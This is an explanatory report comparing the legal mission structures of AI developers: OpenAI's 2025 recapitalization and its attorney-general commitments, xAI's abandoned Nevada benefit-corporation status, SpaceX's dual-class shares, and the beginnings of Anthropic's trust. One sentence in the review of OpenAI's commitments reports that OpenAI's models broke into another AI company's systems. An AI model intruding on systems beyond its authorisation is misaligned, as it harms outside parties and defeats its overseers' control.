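# How Other AI Developers Chose Their Mission Structures After OpenAI's Recapitalization

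## The legal forms an AI company can take, and what OpenAI settled on in October 2025

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have legally committed themselves to a public purpose as well as to profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, and an outside trust elects most of its board. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, was a Nevada benefit corporation but later dropped that status. "Mission-bound governance" here means legal terms that oblige or empower someone to put a stated public purpose ahead of or alongside profit.

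In October 2025, OpenAI recapitalized by exchanging capped profit rights for ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit kept formal control of that corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware published the conditions on which they allowed the deal, so its terms are unusually well documented. Other AI developers chose their structures before the deal, during the long negotiation over it, and after it. How those structures compare with OpenAI's depends on what each legal form does and who can hold a company to its purpose under it.

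### Boards, charters and duties

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, the stockholders, who elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it makes the final decision on the largest matters, such as a sale of the company. The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is the company's founding document. It is filed publicly and sets the classes of shares, the votes each class carries and the company's purpose. Bylaws rank below the charter, cover procedure and are easier to change. In Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated, the board ordinarily must propose a change to the charter, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. A charter can also require a supermajority, a vote well above half, for particular changes.

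Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with loyalty and care on behalf of someone else. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the traditional view that directors had a duty to maximize value for stockholders. In practice, courts seldom second-guess a decision by informed directors with no personal conflict, so the board of an ordinary company can delay a product over safety worries and defend the delay as prudent business. The duty constrains directors when they want to give up a great deal of stockholders' money to benefit outsiders and cannot show how stockholders would gain too. An AI developer that permanently refused to release its most profitable model might be in that position.

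### Conventional companies, nonprofit control and special shares

A conventional structure is an ordinary for-profit corporation with no legally stated public purpose and no outside body with power over its board. Its founders may publish a mission and sincerely believe in it, but nobody can enforce it in court. Management can drop the mission without a vote, so it lasts only as long as the people who control the board want it to.

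Nonprofit control puts a charity above the business. A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and its property must be used for that purpose too. When California officials questioned OpenAI in December 2024, they cited clauses in its founding documents that make its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" (The Markup, 2025). The state attorney general enforces these obligations. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as all of humanity. Stockholders in the business cannot vote to end nonprofit control. The nonprofit's own board would have to give it up, and an attorney general could go to court to stop that.

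From 2019 until the October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI was a nonprofit that managed a for-profit subsidiary. The practical weakness of this form is that the charity's board may depend on people who are free to leave. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he was back four days later.

Special share classes separate votes from ownership. The common version is the supervoting share, which carries more votes than its economic stake would give. SpaceX's Class B shares, for example, carry ten votes each. Open MIC's *Investor Brief*, which argues against such structures at AI companies, cites Reuters reporting that nobody can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive without his consent. A narrower version gives one holder a specific power, such as choosing directors, with little or no claim on profits.

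Neither version commits the company to a purpose. A founder with supervoting shares can defend a mission against impatient investors or abandon it over their protests. Eliminating a special class generally requires a charter amendment that its holders approve, because Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on changes that would harm its rights. If a charity owns the special shares, the attorney general's oversight of the charity extends to how it uses them, but no public official has a comparable role when a founder owns them.

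Companies can combine these forms. Since October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit has held a special class of stock in its public benefit corporation. Most AI developers with a legally stated mission have chosen to be public benefit corporations.

### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company. Delaware created its version in 2013, and the bank Amalgamated and the online education company Coursera both use it. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The board must then balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. No interest ranks above the others, so a board could give the public benefit very little weight in one decision and a great deal in the next,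 and argue both times that it had balanced the three interests.

Directors have strong protection when they strike that balance. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies their duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The public benefit does not give them a duty to the people it is supposed to serve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company shield its directors from damages and pay their legal costs.

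The company must report to its stockholders at least once every two years. The report must include the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, factual information on the results, and an assessment of success. The company does not have to publish the report or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (Olson, 2026) reports that a funding round in early 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which makes a 2% stake worth about $17 billion. Once its shares trade on a national exchange, a holder of $2 million worth could sue. A listing would therefore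 let many more people sue, but all of them would be investors, who may well be suing because the company has spent too much on its mission.

Leaving the PBC form used to be harder, because a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to remove the public benefit from its charter or to merge into a company without one. In the 2017 text of the law, Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), the heading of section 363 still reads "votes required; appraisal rights", and teaching materials from AALS (2021), the association of American law schools, have an appendix on when the section required that vote. The original act of the Delaware General Assembly also gave appraisal rights, the right to have a court set a fair cash price for their shares, to stockholders who objected when a conventional company became a PBC.

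Delaware replaced Section 363 of its General Corporation Law in 2020. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can now give up that status through an ordinary charter amendment, which requires a board proposal and approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. A company that wants to keep the old two-thirds vote requirement has to write it into its own charter. Section 363 now only bars mergers between nonprofit corporations and PBCs, so a nonprofit cannot become a PBC by merging with one.

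These rules allow directors to pursue a public purpose more than they compel them to. A director who wants to spend stockholders' money on the purpose has a solid defence against a claim of breach of duty, but one who prefers profit meets little resistance, because the intended beneficiaries cannot sue, the legal test is lenient and an ordinary majority of the stock can delete the purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* says a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission", which is stronger than Delaware's requirement to balance interests. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, came closer to the statute in May 2025 when he said that the new company would have "to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission".

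A PBC's certificate of incorporation can impose duties on directors that the statute does not. After OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would form a PBC, Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and advocacy groups, warned that the directors would by default have no primary duty to the charitable mission. The campaign said that only a change to the certificate's default terms could give them one. The attorneys general later obtained such a change for one category of decisions.

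### From the plan of December 2024 to the terms of October 2025

OpenAI's subsidiary had capped its investors' profits and reserved anything above the caps for the nonprofit. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that, as The Fletcher School explains, would have turned the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business with shares and no profit caps. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024. On December 27 OpenAI published its plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the whole business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no special powers.

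OpenAI dropped that plan in just over four months. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the company was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. On May 5 Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control, and he attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and with the offices of the two attorneys general. The business would still become a PBC and lose its profit cap. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reports that Taylor declined that day to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. Altman conceded that a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily.

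OpenAI announced the final terms on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The stakes imply that the company was worth about $500 billion, so the warrant would start to pay out at a value of around $5 trillion, assuming no new shares are issued.

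Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) sets the result beside both the old structure and the abandoned plan. The main differences, with AGI standing for artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better technology that OpenAI aims to build, are these:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Sole power to appoint directors, shared power to remove them, approval of safety and security decisions |
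| Mission and profit | Mission first | At best, a balance | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% by press reports, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion by press reports, or 9–19% | 26% and the warrant, with no claim to profits above a cap |
| Attorneys general | Oversight of the business through the nonprofit | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversight of the nonprofit's use of its powers and of 20 specific commitments |
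| Say over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No provision | No right beyond the powers above |

The group judged the outcome much better than the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Whether the foundation gained or lost money is harder to tell, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the full terms of the warrant nor the details of the old profit caps. The campaigners also worry that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed over caution in releasing models, because the foundation gains if the share price rises tenfold.

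The foundation's control does not rest on its 26%. It rests on a separate special class, Class N stock, whose terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). While the foundation holds that stock, its board alone appoints the directors of the PBC, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its governance guidelines or the article of its charter that states the mission;
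- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for Class B shares, create other stock that votes on directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that falls disproportionately on the Class N holder.

Other stockholders can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. With the stakes held in October 2025, if the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining stock to succeed. Microsoft would have to be among them, since everyone else together held only 47%. The foundation would then choose the replacement, so the power is more useful to investors for threatening an individual director than for gaining control.

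Dismissing the chief executive may be harder than replacing directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was once enough. This is a brief e-commerce newsletter item with little detail, and the claim comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Musk. Even if the claim is right, the foundation could first replace directors who refused.

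### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, each agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments that largely overlap. The central commitment is that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or anything else. This clause is in the charter and overrides the balancing duty that Delaware law would otherwise impose. Its scope is uncertain because OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain criticized the clause for not explicitly covering other matters where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

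The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to change a model's safeguards or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee must remain part of the foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but may observe its meetings. The PBC must give the foundation access to its research, models and staff.

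Other commitments are closer to ordinary good governance. Independent directors must form a majority of the PBC's board, although the board itself decides who counts as independent. The company must report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware requires of a PBC. It must also abide by the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles that is separate from its certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain argued that this promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the certificate.

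Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. The foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. This notice does not give the attorney general a veto, but it allows time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and prepare an objection. The agreement does not stop the foundation's board from giving up its Class N stock, though a board that did so would still have to answer to the attorneys general for its duty to the mission.

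The attorneys general can act if the foundation's directors neglect the mission or if OpenAI breaks the commitments, and stockholders with large enough stakes can sue over the balancing duty. Members of the public, the intended beneficiaries, have to rely on the attorneys general.

Critics disagree about whether the foundation is too weak or too strong. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who is concerned about what such directors can do to investors, argues that the foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board that fired Altman. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes him as saying that they are "probably not going to do anything crazy" in the near term, but that a governance arrangement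 has to work under their successors too.

The two views are more compatible than they seem, because the foundation has a lot of power on paper but the people who hold it have little reason to use it against the company. At the closing, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. The best evidence against Weissman's view is Kolter's court testimony in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. When and why the committee made these requests is not public.

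### Musk's lawsuit and the changes of 2026

The testimony came in Musk's suit against the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. He accused Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Ending the for-profit status would have undone the October 2025 terms.

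On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI after the three-year time limit, as Fortune (2026) reported. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit.

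Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The trial left open whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so OpenAI's structure rests on what two attorneys general accepted, and no court has endorsed it on the merits. California's inquiry also continued after the deal. The opinion article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) reports that Bonta's office confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

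OpenAI's ownership shifted during 2026, but its control rules did not change. A funding round raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation, and new shares dilute existing holders. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, which would be about 23% of that valuation, though Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still gave 26% in November. Dilution takes away some of the foundation's weight in a two-thirds vote to remove a director, but leaves its Class N rights intact. Bracy points out that the foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still control the board. Not For Private Gain found no amendment to the PBC's charter between the restructuring and September 2026.

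The campaigners reviewed 20 commitments that September. From public evidence, they confirmed that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it had kept eight more. They marked three as potentially broken, including the mission-only rule on safety, which they questioned after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Two were not yet due. One of these required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board within a year, and OpenAI met it that same month by appointing Paul Christiano. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals, but that outsiders can hardly judge how well it works because the company has to disclose so little.

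A stock-market listing is the next event that could change the terms. OpenAI announced an IPO filing in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026), and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the IPO. Fried would not be surprised if a poor valuation led OpenAI to go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement.

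### Which choices could be a response

OpenAI's outcome became public in two steps, each of which could have influenced only the decisions other developers made afterward. Before May 5, 2025, anyone looking to OpenAI as a model saw a company that seemed to be leaving nonprofit control. From that day it was clear that the nonprofit would keep control, but the size of its stake and the conditions the attorneys general would set were still undecided. Both became public on October 28.

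A rival's structure can be a response to OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control only if the rival chose it after May 5, 2025, and a response to the full terms only if it chose after October 28. Earlier events at OpenAI, such as the firing of Altman in November 2023 or the plan of December 2024, may have influenced earlier choices, but the outcome could not have. A later date makes influence possible but doesn't prove it. Founders who chose a conventional company in 2026 may have studied OpenAI's troubles, or may have taken the default form that their lawyers and investors knew best, and only their own statements or documents can establish which.

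## xAI: a benefit corporation that stopped being one

xAI took on a legal commitment to the public good and gave it up again before OpenAI had announced any plan to restructure. Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot, became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 9, 2024. Few people outside the company seem to have known until August 25, 2025, when CNBC reported it in the middle of the argument over OpenAI's own future.

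### At most fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on March 9, 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an April 14 printout from the state's business portal, lists for-profit articles of incorporation (Nevada's name for the charter) and no amendment. This does not show whether the articles included a public-benefit commitment, because a Nevada benefit corporation is a for-profit corporation whose articles also declare that status. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, a trade-press summary of CNBC's story, dates the commitment to xAI's incorporation. If so, xAI was a benefit corporation for fourteen months at most.

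The Information reported xAI's benefit-corporation status in late 2023. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’* quotes the purpose in the Nevada filing as having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment considered together. The wording comes almost directly from the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, which defines "general public benefit" this way and makes it a purpose of every benefit corporation in the state. Nevada also lets companies add a specific benefit, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge, while Delaware requires at least one. Press accounts of xAI's filing mention no specific benefit, and the quoted purpose does not mention artificial intelligence.

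Gizmodo described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder wrote that its structure mirrored theirs. xAI's structure did resemble that of Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit still managed OpenAI's business.

### What Nevada law asked of xAI

Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community, the local and global environment, and the company's ability to achieve its public purpose. They need not rank any of these above the others unless the company has stated that a specific benefit named in its articles comes first. A Nevada company can therefore adopt a priority rule somewhat like the one that now governs OpenAI's safety decisions without negotiating with an attorney general. No account of xAI's articles mentions such a rule.

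The most concrete obligation is an annual benefit report. The company must send it to every shareholder within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year and post it on its website, though the public copy may omit directors' pay and proprietary information. The report must describe how far the company created a public benefit and what got in the way. It must also assess the company's social and environmental performance against a standard written by an organization with no material financial relationship to the company. If the directors think the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose, they must explain how. The company can apply the standard itself, and nobody has to audit the result, although The Decoder wrote that an outsider had to assess xAI every year.

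Even so, this is more than Delaware's private report to stockholders every two years.

Enforcement is where the Nevada form is weak. A claim that the company has neglected its purpose, or has failed to publish its report, can come only from:

- the company itself;
- one of its directors;
- a shareholder with at least 2% of a class or series of its shares;
- an owner, or group of owners, with at least 5% of its parent company;
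- anyone else whom its articles or bylaws authorize to sue.

The public has no claim, because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Shareholders who qualify to sue cannot win money damages from the company or its directors for failing to create a public benefit, and the ordinary legal presumptions favor the directors' business decisions. They can win at most a court order and, where the company had no justification, legal costs. In a young private company, the people with 2% stakes are mostly founders and venture investors, who would be paying for a lawsuit that could not increase the value of their shares.

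A founder who wanted the commitment to bind could take the unusual step of naming a charity or a university in the articles of incorporation and giving it the right to sue. Gizmodo concluded that no outside body could hold xAI to its promise. That seems to have been true because xAI apparently chose not to give any outside body that right.

On paper, giving up benefit corporation status is harder in Nevada than in Delaware, where a majority of the voting stock has been enough since 2020. A Nevada company needs at least two-thirds of the votes in each class or series of shares, including shares that normally cannot vote. The same threshold applies to a merger that would end the status and to an unusual sale of substantially all the company's property. Anyone with more than a third of any single series could therefore have blocked xAI's change. How the shareholders voted is not public, but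 if xAI followed the law, its investors either supported the change or held too little of their own series to stop it.

Shareholders who object when a company adopts benefit status can require it to buy their shares at market value. The chapter gives no such right to shareholders who object when a company drops the status, even if they invested because of the mission.

### The dropped status and the missing report

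Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works through American courts, brought the records to light. According to its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, it focuses mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI and biotechnology. LASST also filed a brief, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, against xAI's attempt to block a California law on disclosing training data, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). That is a reason to read its criticism as advocacy, but the end of xAI's benefit corporation status is a matter of public record. TipRanks' *Elon Musk’s xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* reports that the status had ended by May 9, 2024, and that xAI did not restore it after merging with X, Musk's social network, the following year.

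CNBC also reported, according to MediaPost, that xAI had failed to deliver the annual reports on its social and environmental impact. No benefit report from the company has come to light. But xAI was a benefit corporation so briefly that it seems to have missed one report at most. If its fiscal year matched the calendar year, its first report, for 2023, would have been due at the end of April 2024, about ten days before the last date on which it could still have been a benefit corporation. If its fiscal year ended in March, no report would have come due before the status ended. xAI may also have sent shareholders a report that it never posted, which would still have broken the rule on publication.

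MediaPost, citing CNBC, also reports that a month after the change xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI and its supplier had promised pollution controls, but these were not in place by the time of the report, and the civil rights organization NAACP was suing xAI for alleged violations of the Clean Air Act.

The law makes it doubtful that xAI dropped its environmental commitment in order to install the turbines, though the order of events suggests that motive. As a benefit corporation, xAI would have had to consider the Memphis community and its air, but its directors could still have installed the turbines. Residents could not have sued under the benefit-corporation law, and the Clean Air Act applies to a company whatever its legal form. Keeping the status would have affected disclosure, because xAI's report for 2024 would have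 had to assess its environmental performance against an outside standard, and xAI would have had to publish that assessment on its website.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk was already suing OpenAI when xAI dropped its benefit corporation status. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a charitable mission for profit, while xAI quietly gave up a similar but much weaker commitment.

Musk's lawyers kept using the old description in their filings. In May 2025, a year after the change, his lawyer Marc Toberoff called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI". CNBC took this as a sign that even Musk's attorney did not know xAI's status had changed. That is the most charitable explanation and probably the right one, since OpenAI's lawyers could have looked it up in a public register. The mistake was common. That same month, Fortune (2025)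 listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations, in its report on OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control.

Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have explained the change in public. Musk came closest on April 30, 2026, when OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined him at the trial. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, the brain-implant company Neuralink and xAI were all for-profit businesses, and that xAI had not released its most current models as open source. Savitt then asked why, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much, Musk had never formed a nonprofit to build artificial general intelligence. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk replied. "Why would I create another one?"

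This answered Savitt's question effectively, and it fits Musk's legal theory that OpenAI had taken gifts as a charity and used them for private gain. xAI was never a charity and took its money from investors who expected a return, so its change of status broke no promise to donors. Musk could consistently want each company to keep to the terms on which it had raised its money.

The answer does not address xAI's status as a benefit corporation, though. Musk had given xAI a public purpose in 2023, and his side was still citing it in 2025, in a lawsuit about whether a company should keep to its purpose. Savitt also brought up the bid that Musk and a group of for-profit investors made for OpenAI's assets on February 10, 2025, implying that Musk would have run them as a business. At the time of the bid, xAI had been without its benefit status for nine months.

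OpenAI argues that Musk was never attached to the nonprofit form. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes him in 2017 discussing a move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp", informal terms for a company with a public mission and an ordinary company. OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, published this in response to a filing in which Musk presented his remarks as support for keeping OpenAI "essentially philanthropic". The excerpt shows that he was open to a commercial structure in 2017, but that is weak evidence for why he changed xAI in 2024. The jury did not have to decide whether he was sincere, because it found that he had sued too late.

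### Inside SpaceX

Musk has since combined xAI with his other companies twice, each time taking it further from any stated public purpose. xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, describes both deals as transactions between entities under common control, meaning Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

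xAI had already given up its benefit status, so two rules did not apply to these deals. If it had kept the status, the purchase could have left xAI as a subsidiary with its own public purpose, and Nevada law would have allowed anyone with 5% of SpaceX to sue to enforce that purpose. Ending the status through a merger would have required the two-thirds vote of every class.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its mission is not in the purpose clause of its charter. Under SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the company exists "to engage in any lawful act or activity" open to a for-profit corporation, which is the standard wording for a conventional company. The share provisions come closest to a public purpose in a rule that lets holders of high-vote shares transfer them to a tax-exempt nonprofit if the holder, the holder's family or entities they control elect most of the nonprofit's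 directors. That rule keeps the votes under the control of the holder's circle and does not affect how SpaceX develops AI.

SpaceX's initial public offering closed on June 15, 2026, and raised about $85.7 billion, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX's *8-K* (2026), a notice to investors, records that a new charter and new bylaws took effect the same day. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each, and their holders also elect a majority of the board. Class C shares have no vote except where the law requires one.

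Musk controls the Class B shares. The published figures for his share of the total vote differ with their date and basis:

- Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put it at 85.1% before the listing;
- a letter from fund overseers, which Fortune (2026) described in May, calculated 79%, on 42% of the equity;
- Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), an AFP story from the eve of trading, expected more than 82% once the shares were listed.

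Any of these would let him decide an ordinary shareholder vote alone. Even if his total fell below half, he would still choose most of the directors as long as he kept a majority of the Class B votes. Only a Class B vote can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. The fund overseers objected that he could therefore be fired only if he voted against himself, and that the arrangement broke the principle of one vote per share.

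SpaceX is also a "controlled company", meaning that one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its governance rules, including the requirement that a majority of directors be independent, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to use exemptions. OpenAI, by contrast, promised the attorneys general that a majority of its directors would be independent.

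Shareholders have also lost the class action, the most practical way to sue over small individual losses. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* reports that the bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear it, and bar class actions in both. The arbitration rules are otherwise close to ordinary court procedure, and a judge can review decisions for legal errors. The restriction matters much less to a fund with billions of dollars at stake than to someone with a few hundred shares.

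Different classes of shares can also protect a mission. Anthropic's listing documents set up five classes of common stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only one is for sale. Anthropic's outside trust uses another to elect directors. SpaceX's extra votes belong to its founder, Elon Musk, and are not tied to a mission. Musk could make xAI put safety ahead of revenue over the objections of every other shareholder, but nobody inside the company could stop him from doing the opposite. No public official has the kind of agreement with SpaceX that California and Delaware have with OpenAI.

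xAI is also now one part of a much larger business. Axios reported that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, with xAI and X included, and that it planned to use xAI to develop data centers in orbit. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A company with a formal public mission thus rents some of its capacity from the group that absorbed a company without one.

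### Whether xAI followed OpenAI

Because news of xAI's change came out in August 2025, it is easy to read it as part of a retreat from public missions that OpenAI led. The dates rule that out:

| Date | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2023 | Incorporates in Nevada | A nonprofit manages a capped-profit business |
| November 2023 | Is a benefit corporation | The board fires Altman, who returns four days later |
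| By May 9, 2024 | Ends its benefit status | Structure unchanged |
| December 27, 2024 | | Publishes its plan for a PBC without nonprofit control |
| March 28, 2025 | Acquires X | |
| May 5, 2025 | | Announces that the nonprofit will keep control |
| August 25, 2025 | CNBC reports the end of its benefit status | |
| October 28, 2025 | | Completes the recapitalization |
| February 2, 2026 | Becomes part of SpaceX | |

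xAI ended its status more than 17 months before the recapitalization and more than seven months before OpenAI published the plan that Fortune (2024) reported in December 2024. The two companies also moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and xAI gave up the equivalent Nevada form and put nothing in its place.

There is no evidence that the firing of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 influenced xAI's decision to drop its benefit corporation status, though it could have. The OpenAI board that fired him had a legal duty to a mission, and Musk might have concluded that he should not give directors such a duty. That lesson would hardly have applied to xAI, because the directors of a Nevada benefit corporation have far less power than OpenAI's nonprofit board. A dislike of paperwork, or a request from investors or their lawyers, would explain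 the change just as well.

The case for imitation is stronger at the start. xAI adopted a public purpose in 2023, when its two best-known American rivals already had one, and Musk had reason to set himself apart from OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own. This is still an inference from timing and press reports, because the purpose clause is the state's standard text and doesn't show anyone's reasons for adopting it.

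### What the label cost xAI

xAI became a benefit corporation by declaring itself one in its articles at the start, when Musk had few other shareholders to persuade. Keeping the status required a report that xAI seems never to have published, and no regulator was responsible for requesting one. xAI gave up the status through a shareholder vote and a filing with the secretary of state. No official had to approve the change, and the benefit-corporation law did not require xAI to announce it. The public learned of it more than 15 months later because a nonprofit went through the records. OpenAI had a charity's assets to account for, so it needed about a year of negotiation with two attorneys general to change its structure, and it accepted binding conditions in return.

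xAI was an unusually easy case. Nevada's two-thirds rule could be a serious obstacle in a company with several independent blocks of investors, any one of which might refuse. It offers much less protection where the founder dominates and the investors have backed him for financial reasons. A shareholder who cared about the mission would have needed a large stake in some series to use the veto, and none is known to have tried.

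## Anthropic's Trust before the share listing: who could amend it

xAI's public purpose lasted as long as its shareholders wanted it to, because nobody else had a say. Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, set up a second body beside its shareholders. The members of this Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) own no Anthropic stock, yet they elect directors. How well such a body can protect a mission depends on who can change its powers. The main document on that point is the trust agreement, which the public could not read until late October 2026. Before then, outsiders worked from a company announcement, an article by the company's lawyers and successive versions of the charter.

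Anthropic chose this design before OpenAI's troubles became public. In its 2023 account, Anthropic traced the Trust to a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the investment documents of its 2021 Series A, or first major funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to test and revise the design with corporate lawyers and scholars. It then wrote the Trust into its charter at the close of its later Series C round. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) dates the arrangement to June 2023. OpenAI's board fired Altman five months after that date, and the recapitalization came more than two years after it, so neither can explain the choice. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI's earlier move toward profit may have influenced them.

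### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

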